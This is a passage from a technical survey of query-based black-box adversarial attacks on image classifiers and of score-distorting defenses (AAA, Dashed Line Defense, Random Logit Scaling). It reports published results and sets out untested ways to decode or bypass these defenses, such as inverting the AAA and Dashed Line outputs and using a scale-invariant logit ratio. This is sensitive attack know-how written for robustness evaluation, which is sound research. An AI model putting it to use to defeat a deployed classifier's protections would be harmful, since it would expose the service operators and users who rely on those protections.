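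The distance measure also favors the attacker. PopSkipJump returns a point near the boundary, but it may be on the side where the correct label is still more likely. To measure distance, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the network's true probabilities to move each point onto the boundary, which a real attacker can't do. Even then, an image on the boundary fools a randomized classifier only about half the time.

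### The same attack on a fixed budget

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) tested PopSkipJump on 100 CIFAR-10 images that the undefended network classified correctly. The attack had 20,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 limit of 3.

| Input noise ν | Clean accuracy | Images that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |
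| 0.1 | 36% | 33% |

Noise of 0.02, which hardly affects honest users, made no clear difference. The undefended network scored 47% in one set of runs and 41% in another, so a change of six points means little. Noise of 0.05 helped, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. With more noise than that, the classifier makes so many mistakes on its own that the attacker hardly has to do anything. Random cropping gave no consistent protection. Between 23% and 49% of images withstood the attack, depending on the crop size. The claim of "almost no extra robustness" is therefore correct for light noise and for cropping, but not for heavy noise when the attacker can make only a limited number of queries.

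HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.18 after 5,000 queries on an undefended network of the same design, yet PopSkipJump, with four times as many queries, found no adversarial example within a distance of 3 for nearly half the images. One possible reason for this gap is that Zimmer and colleagues evaluated the points exactly as PopSkipJump returned them, and many may have been just on the correctly classified side of the boundary. Moving those points slightly across the boundary would then have turned many failures into successes.

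The attack failed 97% of the time on undefended ImageNet images, even with 40,000 queries and a limit of 21. PopSkipJump's formula sets the probe length to √d/100 times the distance from the original. For an ImageNet picture, the probe is almost four times as long as that distance, which is far too long to find the shape of the boundary nearby. If Zimmer and colleagues kept the formula, the result reflects a badly tuned attack.

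Earlier tests of noise against label-only attacks call for similar caution. Byun and colleagues included three such attacks in the tests in which they found that small input noise gave strong protection, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues knew of no earlier label-only attack designed for random answers.

### Defenses that leave the label alone

Input noise and random model switching disturb the labels near the boundary, but a defense that rewrites the scores and keeps the predicted label has no effect on HopSkipJump, because each query returns the same label as before. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) write in *Dashed Line Defense* that their method, which changes the gap between the top two scores, "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. Random logit scaling also has no effect on these attacks, because multiplying all the logits by one positive number cannot change which is largest.

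A defense that distorts the scores but preserves the predicted label can't make an attack need more queries than the best label-only attack, because the attacker can ignore the scores. A provider could get that much protection by returning only the label. Distorted scores are therefore worthwhile only if honest users need a confidence value and the distorted one is still good enough for them.

Chen and colleagues suggested defending against their attack by restricting queries near the decision boundary or by answering "unknown" when confidence is low. Both defenses target low-confidence images, as does the proposal by Zimmer and colleagues to add noise only for such images.

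### What label-only attacks cost now

Defenders can reply that forcing attackers to rely on labels still helps, because label-only attacks need far more queries. Chen and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 show how strong this argument was in 2019. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
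| Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

By interpolation between these figures, Boundary Attack needed about 14,000 queries to bring half the images within the usual limit of 0.05, and HopSkipJump needed about 1,200. Square Attack's median was 11, so HopSkipJump needed about a hundred times as many queries as the best attack that uses scores. But 1,200 queries is about what NES needs with full access to the scores. It is also well within the usual budget of 10,000, and would cost less than $3 at the 2018 price. The defenders' reply is therefore weak for untargeted attacks, because hiding the scores increases the number of queries but hardly prevents the attack. The reply is much stronger for targeted attacks, where even 20,000 queries left the median distance well above the limit.

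Newer attacks use fewer queries because they don't estimate a direction from random probes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, RayS and ADBA. Both change every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, and look for the pattern of ups and downs that fools the classifier at the smallest r. To test a new pattern, the attacker flips the signs of the changes in one block of the image and queries the classifier at the smallest r found so far. If the classifier still mislabels the image, the new pattern is at least as good, so one label is enough to decide. The blocks start at half the image and halve in size at each level.

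RayS then runs a binary search to find the new best r exactly. ADBA tests blocks in pairs and runs a longer comparison only when both flips succeed. Testing five levels, down to blocks of 1/32 of the image, takes 62 queries, one per block, plus any needed for comparisons.

By Liu and colleagues' bound, testing random sign patterns over a whole CIFAR-10 image could take about 15 trillion tries to reach a cosine similarity of even 0.1 with the gradient. Testing blocks of pixels works because neighboring pixels tend to need changes in the same direction, and because the attacker doesn't need most of the signs. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs of the largest 20–30% of gradient entries right is enough for success rates above 70%.

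Their own attack uses the frequencies in the original image to choose its first pattern without any queries, and later flips regions that follow that pattern instead of equal blocks. They designed it for budgets of fewer than 100 queries and report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially when queries are scarce. They also tested it on commercial services. Blacklight, a defense that flags suspiciously similar queries, detected none of the attacks. This weakens the argument that forcing an attacker to send more queries makes the attack easier to catch.

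Other recent papers also aim to reduce the number of queries these attacks need. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes how to do this with gradients from substitute models, which requires the attacker to have suitable ones. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods. *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks, which have needed the most queries when only labels are available.

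These reductions in queries may not carry over to a randomized classifier. RayS and ADBA keep the smallest r at which the classifier has made a mistake. If noise produces one false label at an r that is too small, later patterns will mostly fail the test, and the search stalls much as Square Attack does when noise lowers its stored record. SurFree, another label-only attack, also assumes consistent answers, but Zimmer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing it only against a deterministic defense. An attacker facing input noise may therefore still need an attack like PopSkipJump, despite the extra queries, while one facing rewritten scores can use whichever label-only attack needs the fewest queries.

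## Rewriting scores to point attackers the wrong way

If a defense always distorts the same query in the same way, an attacker can't remove the distortion by averaging repeated queries. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a defense, AAA, in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. (They are a different team from the one behind HopSkipJump.) After the network has classified an image, AAA changes the logits so that the margin often appears to rise when it is really falling, but keeps the predicted label the same. An attacker who keeps every change that seems to lower the margin can therefore make the classifier more certain of the correct answer.

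### Intervals that slope the wrong way

AAA reverses the slope of the reported margin only within short intervals of length τ and keeps the overall trend. A cruder defense would reverse the whole scale, reporting a large margin whenever the true one is small, but users would then see high confidence on the images that are hardest for the network.

The defender first computes the true margin l₀ as the gap between the two highest logits. The correct label is unknown at this point, so the defender assumes that the prediction is right. The middle of the interval that contains l₀ is called the attractor:

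lₐ = (⌈l₀/τ⌉ − ½) × τ

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Subtracting ½ keeps the attractor away from zero, where a small error could change the label. The linear version of the defense, AAA-linear, then reflects the true margin about the attractor:

lₜ = lₐ − α(l₀ − lₐ)

Here lₜ is the margin the defender wants to show, and α sets how steeply it slopes the wrong way. Chen and colleagues used τ = 6 and α = 1, which puts the attractor at 3 for every margin between 0 and 6. If the true margin is 5, which is 2 above the attractor, the defense shows 3 − 2 = 1. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 4, the defense shows 2. The attacker sees a rise from 1 to 2 and discards a step that lowered the true margin.

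In the running example, the defense would report the margin of 2.0 as 4.0 and the probe's margin of 1.97 as 4.03. The attacker would then measure a difference of +0.03 instead of the true −0.03.

A search that starts at a true margin of 5 therefore drifts up toward 6, where the shown margin is close to zero. From there it can succeed only if a single change takes the true margin from about 6 to below zero. A larger τ increases the drop required, and Chen and colleagues found that it generally improves protection.

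The second version, AAA-sine, replaces the straight lines with a wave. The formula that Fu and colleagues give for it simplifies to

lₜ = l₀ + ατ sin(2πl₀/τ)

with α = 0.7 by default. The table compares the two curves for τ = 6.

| True margin | Shown by AAA-linear | Shown by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.64 |
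| just above 0 | almost 6 | almost 0 |

The sine curve has a local minimum at a true margin of 4.28, where the reported margin is 0.19, and a local maximum at 1.72, where the reported margin is 5.81. Between those points, the reported margin rises as the true margin falls. The attacker therefore sees the wrong direction over 43% of each interval and the correct direction over the rest.

### Showing a false margin with a reasonable confidence

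To produce the new scores, the defender adjusts the logits z to minimize

|margin(z) − lₜ| + β |confidence(z) − pₜ|

The first term pushes the scores toward the false margin. The second pushes them toward an accurate confidence, pₜ. To get pₜ, the defender divides the original logits by a fixed number, tuned in advance on separate images, and takes the top softmax probability. Chen and colleagues set β = 5 and ran 100 steps of a standard optimizer for each image.

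The defense can satisfy both terms because the margin involves only two classes. In the running example the true confidence is 88%, but a margin of 4.0 between two classes would normally mean 98%. With ten classes, the defender can spread about 10 percentage points over the other eight, each slightly below the runner-up, and show a margin of 4.0 with the confidence still at 88%. Spreading probability this way can only lower the confidence for a given margin. If a true margin of 5 with a confidence of 99% is shown as a margin of 1, the top class can have at most 73%. With β = 5, an error of 1 in the margin counts as much as an error of 20 points in the confidence, so in this case the defense shows the false margin and lets the confidence be wrong.

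The second term could help an attacker who tracks the correct class's probability instead of the margin. Chen and colleagues in effect tested this by running Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. AAA-linear still helped an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy after 2,500 queries was 82.57% with the defense and 71.17% without it. However, they report this test only for adversarially trained networks, which were already hard to attack.

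### The original results

Chen and colleagues' main test used a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The table gives accuracy under attack after 2,500 queries.

| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | Random input noise | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.78% | 87.02% | 91.05% | 94.84% |
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 47.82% | 76.71% |
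| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 64.34% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 68.19% | 85.95% |
| Bandit | 41.03% | 76.25% | 41.65% | 78.36% |

Square Attack stalled, as expected from the defense's design. Accuracy had fallen to 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 queries lowered it by less than one percentage point. Without the defense, accuracy fell from 39.38% to almost zero over the same 2,400 queries. The early successes probably came from Square Attack's first changes, which are its largest and can jump across an interval.

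Part of AAA's lead over adversarial training comes from its higher clean accuracy. Square Attack succeeded on about 15% of the images that AAA-linear had classified correctly and 22.5% of those that the adversarially trained network had. On ImageNet, comparing attack success rates instead of accuracy under attack sometimes reverses the ranking. Under SignHunter, a WideResNet-50 was 56.80% accurate with AAA-linear and 56.22% accurate with adversarial training. But their clean accuracies were 77.17% and 66.30%, so the attack succeeded on about 26% of correctly classified images against AAA and 15% against adversarial training.

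AAA had a clearer advantage when the attacker could make larger changes. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under Square Attack was 63.46% with AAA-linear and 25.19% with adversarial training, though that training had prepared the network for ℓ∞ changes rather than ℓ2 ones. AAA did less well against QueryNet, an attack that trains its own copies of the classifier from the answers to its queries. QueryNet reduced accuracy to 49.63%, and nearly all of the drop came within 100 queries.

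### Why a sine replaced the straight lines

AAA-linear has an obvious weakness, because if the scores always point the wrong way within an interval, the attacker can go in the opposite direction. According to Fu and colleagues, reviewers pointed this out, and AAA-sine was developed in response.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with two modified versions of Square Attack, one that searches in both directions and one that keeps only changes that raise the shown margin. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries.

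| Attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Square Attack | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| both directions | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| opposite direction | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The sine version did three points worse against the ordinary attack but 14 to 19 points better against the modified ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that defenders could easily handle even adaptive attackers. They also argued that such attackers would be rare, because an outsider does not know which defense is running and would need extra queries and a lot of manual work to find out.

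But 100 queries is a very small budget for an attack that has to work out how to move along an unfamiliar curve. An ordinary attack on AAA-linear has done most of what it can by then, while an adaptive attack may just be getting started. The opposite-direction attack also never turns around, so on the sine curve it climbs to the nearest false peak and stays there. It can even get stuck on the linear curve. Suppose the true margin starts at 8, which the defense shows as 10. The attack lowers the true margin to just above 6, where the shown margin is almost 12. The next good step would take the true margin just below 6, but the shown margin would drop to almost zero, so an attacker who accepts only increases would reject that step.

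### Turning around when progress stops

In 2026, two teams tried the obvious next move, and neither paper cites the other. Fu and colleagues call it a reverse tactic, and Dashtbani and colleagues call it the Pendulum attack. It works as follows:

1. Run the attack as usual, keeping each change that lowers the shown margin.
2. After a set number of failures in a row, switch and keep changes that raise it.
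3. After the same number of failures in a row, switch back, and continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

On the sine curve, a search that starts at a true margin of 5 first goes down to the false bottom at 4.28 and stalls. It turns around and climbs to the false peak at 1.72, then turns again and follows a slope that points the right way, down to zero. On the linear curve, the search needs two turns at each border between intervals, one to accept the sudden drop and one to resume the climb.

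The attacker doesn't need to know τ, or even that the defense is AAA, because a stall is the only signal the method uses. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that secrecy protects the defender.

However, turning around does not guarantee progress, because the shown margin rises on both sides of the false bottom. The attack may climb back toward a true margin of 6 and on to the next peak at 7.72, farther from its goal than where it started. It then has to turn again, and the new direction may or may not be better. This probably explains many of the queries the method needs, and why it still fails on some images.

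### Results on three ImageNet networks

Fu and colleagues built the reverse tactic into Square Attack and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The attack reversed after 23 failures in a row, a number they chose because it worked best for the attacker. RegNet-Y is a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines convolutions with a transformer. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack.

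| Network | Attack | No defense | AAA-sine | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | ordinary | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| | with reversal | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| RegNet-Y | ordinary | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% |
| | with reversal | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% |
| MaxViT-T | ordinary | 15.1% | 70.5% | 91.9% |
| | with reversal | 39.1% | 56.3% | 40.6% |

The linear version defended better than the sine version against the ordinary attack on every network, but worse against the reversed attack. Its curve slopes the wrong way everywhere, which consistently misleads an ordinary attacker but lets one who reverses the search direction make steady progress. The sine curve slopes the right way for each kind of attacker about half the time, so it is a mediocre defense against both.

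Fu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the drops of 14 to 62 points on 1,000 images are far too large to be chance. Reversal also worked under an ℓ2 limit of 10 with 1,500 queries, where accuracy on RegNet-Y fell from 70.7% to 51.9% with the sine curve and from 90.1% to 27.3% with the linear one.

An attacker wastes some queries by using reversal against an undefended network. The loss was about four points on two of the networks but 24 on MaxViT-T, so an attacker who doesn't know whether a network is defended may want to start with the ordinary attack.

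Fu and colleagues also tried two more general ways to escape a false bottom. One accepts half the changes that look worse, and the other, simulated annealing, accepts many such changes at first and fewer later. Against AAA-sine, both did worse than the ordinary attack on all three networks. They helped against AAA-linear, but much less than reversal did. On RegNet-Y, annealing lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 68.5%, while reversal lowered it to 17.5%.

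Once the attacker can reverse, AAA-sine protects less than simple input noise in the same experiments. With noise of 0.02, no tactic pushed accuracy below 53.1% on any of the three networks. However, Fu and colleagues did not let the attacker average repeated answers, so they tested AAA, but not noise, against an attack designed to defeat it.

### The Pendulum attack on CIFAR-10

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same idea on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images against AAA-sine. Its success rate was 74.88% with a turn after every 5 consecutive failures and 81.42% with a turn after every 10.

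A run of bad luck can look like a stall, so it matters how many failures in a row an attacker allows before reversing direction. If one change in ten improves the shown margin, the chance of 5 failures in a row is 59%, so an attacker who reverses after 5 will often do so while the current direction still works. The chance is 35% for 10 failures and 9% for 23. Allowing more failures makes early reversals less likely but wastes more queries each time the search really has stalled.

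More queries alone barely helped the ordinary attack. In a separate run, its success rate was 44.0% with 1,000 queries and 46.2% with 10,000. AAA-sine was also not especially strong against attacks that had not been adapted to it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 57.20% of images and SignHunter on 41.00%. Chen and colleagues had reported much lower success rates on ImageNet, but they used the linear curve and a perturbation limit less than a third as large.

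The average number of queries rose from about 115 to 2,946, but these averages cover only successful attacks. The ordinary attack's average against AAA is almost the same as against the undefended network, which suggests that it succeeds on easy images and fails on the rest. If the easy images still take about 115 queries each, the images that only the Pendulum attack can break take about 6,600. At the 2018 price, that is about $16 per image, compared with 28 cents without a defense.

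AAA therefore still forces some attacks to use many queries. But an attacker who needs that many might do better with HopSkipJump, which typically reached the same limit on ImageNet with far fewer.

The two 2026 papers used different interval lengths, which may have made the Pendulum attack look somewhat stronger. Dashtbani and colleagues used intervals of length 4, the setting in AAA's published code, while Fu and colleagues used 6. With shorter intervals, the attacker has less distance to cover on each false slope.

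### What reversal exploits

Dashtbani and colleagues blame AAA's failure on its lack of randomness, so their new defense scales the logits at random. Fu and colleagues instead blame AAA's smoothness, which led them to propose a defense that breaks the curve into disconnected pieces.

Determinism protects AAA from averaging, but it also lets an attacker rely on any pattern in the answers. Against the linear version, an attacker could in principle do much better than reversal. With α = 1, the curve is its own inverse, so if the defense shows a margin of 1, the attacker can apply the same formula to recover the true margin, 3 − (1 − 3) = 5. Anyone who knows τ could decode every answer this way and run an ordinary attack with hardly any extra queries. The confidence correction would introduce some errors, and neither team tested this attack. The sine curve is harder to decode because three different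 true margins in an interval can produce the same shown margin.

Reversal works without any decoding because the distortion is smooth. In the running example, each step changes the true margin by 0.03, while the sine curve slopes the wrong way over a margin range of 2.56. The attacker can therefore take about 85 steps in a row before the slope changes direction, which is plenty of time to notice that the search has stalled and turn around. Adding jumps to the curve is not enough to prevent this. AAA-linear jumps at the end of every interval, yet reversal was more effective against it than against the sine version. A fixed distortion would have to switch between right and wrong slopes about as often as the attacker takes a step, so that neither direction stays reliable for long.

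## Score defenses designed to survive direction reversal

Three papers from 2026 propose score defenses designed to withstand an attacker who reverses direction. Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues published in February, switches between right and wrong slopes every few steps. Dashtbani and colleagues followed in July with Random Logit Scaling, the randomized defense from the averaging tests. In October, Javeri and colleagues proposed Gradient Confusion Defense, which turns the slope sideways instead of reversing it. All three keep the predicted label unchanged. No outside team appears to have tested any of them by December 2026, but their formulas suggest attacks that the designers did not try.

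### Dashed Line Defense

Like AAA, Dashed Line Defense divides the true margin into intervals of length τ. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin, and let r be the distance from b up to the true margin. The defender shows one of two values:

upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower branch: b + hτ − hr

On a graph, the branches start together at the lower end of the interval and spread apart like a "<" sign. The upper branch slopes the right way and the lower one slopes the wrong way. The number h, between 0 and 1, sets how steep each branch is.

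Fu and colleagues choose the branch by a fixed rule. They cut each interval into 50 equal stripes and alternate branches from one stripe to the next. With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each stripe is 0.12 wide. In the running example, where each step lowers the margin by 0.03, the branch changes about every four steps.

| True margin | Branch | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | upper | 3.20 |
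| 1.97 | upper | 3.18 |
| 1.94 | upper | 3.16 |
| 1.91 | lower | 1.23 |
| 1.88 | lower | 1.24 |
| 1.79 | upper | 3.05 |

The first two steps lower both the shown margin and the true margin. The third lowers the shown margin from 3.16 to 1.23. After that, the attacker rejects every further improvement, because every true margin between 0 and 1.91 is shown as more than 1.23. The attacker still accepts some changes that raise the true margin, because on the lower branch a higher true margin is shown as a lower value. The search therefore drifts up toward 6, and it can succeed only if a single change takes the true margin below zero.

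Reversing direction helps the attacker for only a few steps. An attacker who now looks for increases in the shown margin accepts a true margin of 1.88 and the next few improvements, then reaches 1.79, where the shown margin jumps to 3.05. On this upper branch, the shown margin rises only when the true margin does, so the attacker is stuck until it reverses again.

### What the theorems cover

To bound the success of an ordinary attack, Fu and colleagues analyze a version that chooses a branch at random for each query, taking the upper one with probability p. Let ε be the most that one step can change the true margin. An attack that starts at τ or above has to cross the whole last interval, and every step it accepts on the way has to land on the upper branch. Theorem 4.1 concludes that, even with unlimited queries,

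P(success) ≤ p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and steps of at most 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the attack succeeds at most once in 2,048 tries. If one step can change the margin by 2, the exponent is only 2 and the limit rises to 25%.

In the experiments, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against the random version on 29.8% of images with a WideResNet-50, so the theorem's assumptions evidently fail for many images. A starting margin of 6 logits means the correct class is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up, and networks are often less certain than that. Square Attack's first changes are also large.

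For attackers who reverse direction, Theorem 4.2 gives an expected number of turns of at least 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋p(1 − p), which is 99 for steps of 0.03. Fu and colleagues' attacker turns after 23 failures in a row, so 99 turns would use about 2,280 of the 2,500 queries. With steps of 0.5, five turns are enough. The protection therefore depends heavily on the attacker taking small steps.

Both theorems apply to the random version, but the fixed version behaves similarly. When Fu and colleagues tested the fixed version with a MaxViT-T, it assigned 49.93% of the ImageNet validation images to the upper branch.

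### Four tactics against the dashed line

Fu and colleagues used the same limits as in their tests of AAA and the same four versions of Square Attack: the ordinary attack, reversal, accepting half of the changes that look worse, and simulated annealing. The table gives accuracy under attack on images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Tactic | No defense | Dashed line, fixed | Dashed line, random |
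|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | ordinary | 1.6% | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| | reversal | 5.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| | accept half | 36.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| | annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| RegNet-Y | ordinary | 3.1% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| | reversal | 6.9% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| | accept half | 32.4% | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| | annealing | 61.5% | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| MaxViT-T | ordinary | 15.1% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
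| | reversal | 39.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| | accept half | 56.7% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| | annealing | 78.0% | 81.4% | 82.2% |

Reversal, which had reduced AAA-linear's accuracy to 22.2% on the WideResNet-50, was barely more effective against Dashed Line Defense than the ordinary attack. Fu and colleagues therefore met their main goal. On every network, Dashed Line Defense's lowest accuracy over the four tactics was also higher than that of any other defense they compared. On the WideResNet-50 it was 60.9%, compared with 53.1% for input noise of 0.02 and 36.8% for AAA-sine.

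But that 60.9% comes from annealing, a tactic so weak that it left even the undefended network 58.1% accurate, so the defense added less than three points. With an ℓ2 limit of 10 and 1,500 queries, annealing left the undefended MaxViT-T at 81.6% accuracy and the defended one at 81.5%. The lowest score in the table therefore mostly reflects how weak the attack is.

The annealing schedule helps explain this. The attacker accepts a change that raises the shown margin by some amount with probability e^(−amount/T), where the temperature T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% after each query. At the start, the attacker accepts 96% of changes that worsen the margin by one logit, and it takes about 1,070 queries for that share to fall to 37%. The attack therefore moves almost at random for much of its query budget. Fu and colleagues chose these settings because they hurt the defense most, but an attack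 with this schedule would waste queries on any network, so its results are a poor guide to what a well-designed attack could do.

They also varied the pattern of stripes, using a larger perturbation limit of 0.07. Ordinary attacks became more effective only when the upper branch covered more than 90% of each interval. Reversal worked only when the upper branch covered less than 1.5%, or when the stripes were much wider, because the curve then resembles AAA-linear. A defender can therefore choose from a wide range of patterns, at least against these tactics.

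### Recovering the true margin

Fu and colleagues concede that an attacker can break the random version by repeating a query until both possible answers appear. The larger answer comes from the upper branch, which always slopes in the correct direction. They say this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but it takes three, because each query after the first has an even chance of showing the other branch. They did not run the attack, but they recommend the fixed version because of it.

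In the last interval, the attacker can also find the true margin without knowing τ or h, because subtracting the lower formula from the upper one leaves exactly r. For a true margin of 2.0, the answers are 3.2 and 1.2, and their difference is 2.0.

Averaging the answers would also restore the right direction, but very slowly. The mean of the two branches is

b + hτ + (p − h)r

so its slope is p − h, or 0.2 with the published settings. The probe in the running example would lower this mean by 0.006, while a single answer has a spread of 1.0. Reducing the noise in the difference between two points to the size of the signal would take about 55,000 repeats per point. A defender could even set p equal to h, which makes the mean flat, but this would not stop anyone who compares the two answers.

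Repeating a query to the fixed version always gives the same answer. An attacker could instead average over slightly shifted copies of the image, with enough noise to spread the true margins over several stripes. About half the copies would then land on each branch, and the average would again have a slope of about 0.2. This works in principle but would take roughly as many queries as averaging against the random version.

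Another attack, also untested, would take much less work because the two branches never overlap. Within an interval, the upper branch shows only values above b + hτ and the lower branch only values below it. With the published settings, a shown margin between 1.8 and 6 comes from the upper branch of the last interval, so the attacker recovers the true margin by subtracting 1.8 and dividing by 0.7. If the shown margin is below 1.8, the attacker subtracts it from 1.8 and divides by 0.3. The shown margin of 1.227 in the trap then gives (1.8 − 1.227)/0.3 = 1.91, the true margin.

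By this arithmetic, an attacker who knows τ and h can undo the defense with one query per image and run an ordinary Square Attack. The attacker can tell from the formulas which branch an answer comes from, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise. Keeping τ and h secret might not help for long. When a small step crosses from one stripe to the next, the shown margin jumps by about r, as in the drop from 3.16 to 1.23 in the example. Two such jumps in the last interval are enough to estimate both settings. Rounding the scores would hinder the attacker more, especially on the lower branch, where decoding multiplies any error by 3.3.

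### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues draw a new factor m for each query, usually between 0.5 and 10, and multiply every logit by it. This changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two classes i and j:

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^m

A factor above 1 makes the network look more certain, and a factor below 1 makes it look less certain. In the running example, the shown margin can be anything from 1.0 to 20. If only two classes matter, the shown confidence can be anywhere from 73% to almost 100%, when the true value is 88%.

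This quickly stalls an attack that keeps the lowest margin it has seen. After 100 readings of an image with a true margin of 2.0, the smallest factor is typically about 0.59, which makes the lowest reading about 1.19. A new image with a true margin of 1.97 then gives a lower reading about 1.1% of the time, and one with a true margin of 2.03 does so about 0.9% of the time. The attack therefore accepts very few changes, and nearly as many that raise the true margin as lower it.

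The table gives attack success rates without averaging, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. "Best noise" is the lowest success rate for each attack across the four settings that add noise to inputs, logits or features.

| Network | Defense | NES | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | best noise | 84.9% | 46.6% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
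| | scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | best noise | 75.3% | 25.0% | 54.4% | 43.5% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 55.1% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 47.1% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 15.9% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | best noise | 78.3% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 39.5% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79.6% | 27.2% | 58.7% | 20.5% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 79.6% | 1.2% | 41.4% | 15.1% |
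| ResNet-50, ImageNet | best noise | 78.4% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| | scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

Scaling beat the best noise setting in almost every case, and by a wide margin against SignHunter. NES was the hardest attack to stop, as it was for the noise defenses. Bandit nearly always failed on CIFAR-10 when the range was wide. Javeri and colleagues suggest that large factors push some answers so close to certainty that their slope almost disappears, which would leave an attack like Bandit without a slope to follow.

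Dashtbani and colleagues report three success rates for Square Attack on ResNet-18 with factors from 0.5 to 10: 59.9% on 1,000 images, 56.4% in a separate experiment on query budgets, and 69.3% on all 10,000 test images. A random sample of 1,000 would rarely differ from the full set by nine points, so the main table may overstate the protection. The defense also weakens when the attacker can make larger changes. When the limit on changes was 0.1, Square Attack on ResNet-18 succeeded on 93.8% of images with the narrow range of factors and 85.5% with the widest.

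Raising the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the attack's success rate with the narrow range only from 51.3% to 56.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign that the defense makes the model robust rather than just delaying the attack. But a search that has stalled on a misleading record would also gain little from more queries, and an attacker who interprets the scores differently might not stall.

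### A loss that ignores the scale

One random factor multiplies every logit in an answer, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another:

(mz₁ − mz₂)/(mz₁ − mz₃) = (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃)

Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the three highest logits in descending order, and consider the ratio (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃). Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4 = 0.5. If the defender multiplies them by 10, the attacker sees 50, 30 and 10, and the ratio is still 20/40 = 0.5. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attacker can try to lower it instead of the margin, without averaging or extra queries.

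*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced this ratio as a loss for attackers with full access to a network. Very large logits can make the gradient of the usual training loss vanish. In one CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had presented as robust, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and a standard attack failed until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. They warned that extreme rescaling could in principle make the margin loss's gradients vanish too. In their tests on 43 networks, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better, so the ratio works well as an objective for gradient attacks.

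This attack is easy under Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defense works and receives the scaled logits, and so can compute the ratio exactly. The only adaptive attack the team tested against their defense was averaging, and nobody seems to have tried the ratio on it.

The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that badly calibrated classifiers can look robust because their distorted confidence scores interfere with the attacker's search. An attacker who corrects the scale of the confidence scores at test time removes the apparent gain. The study covered miscalibrated models and did not test a scale that changes with every query.

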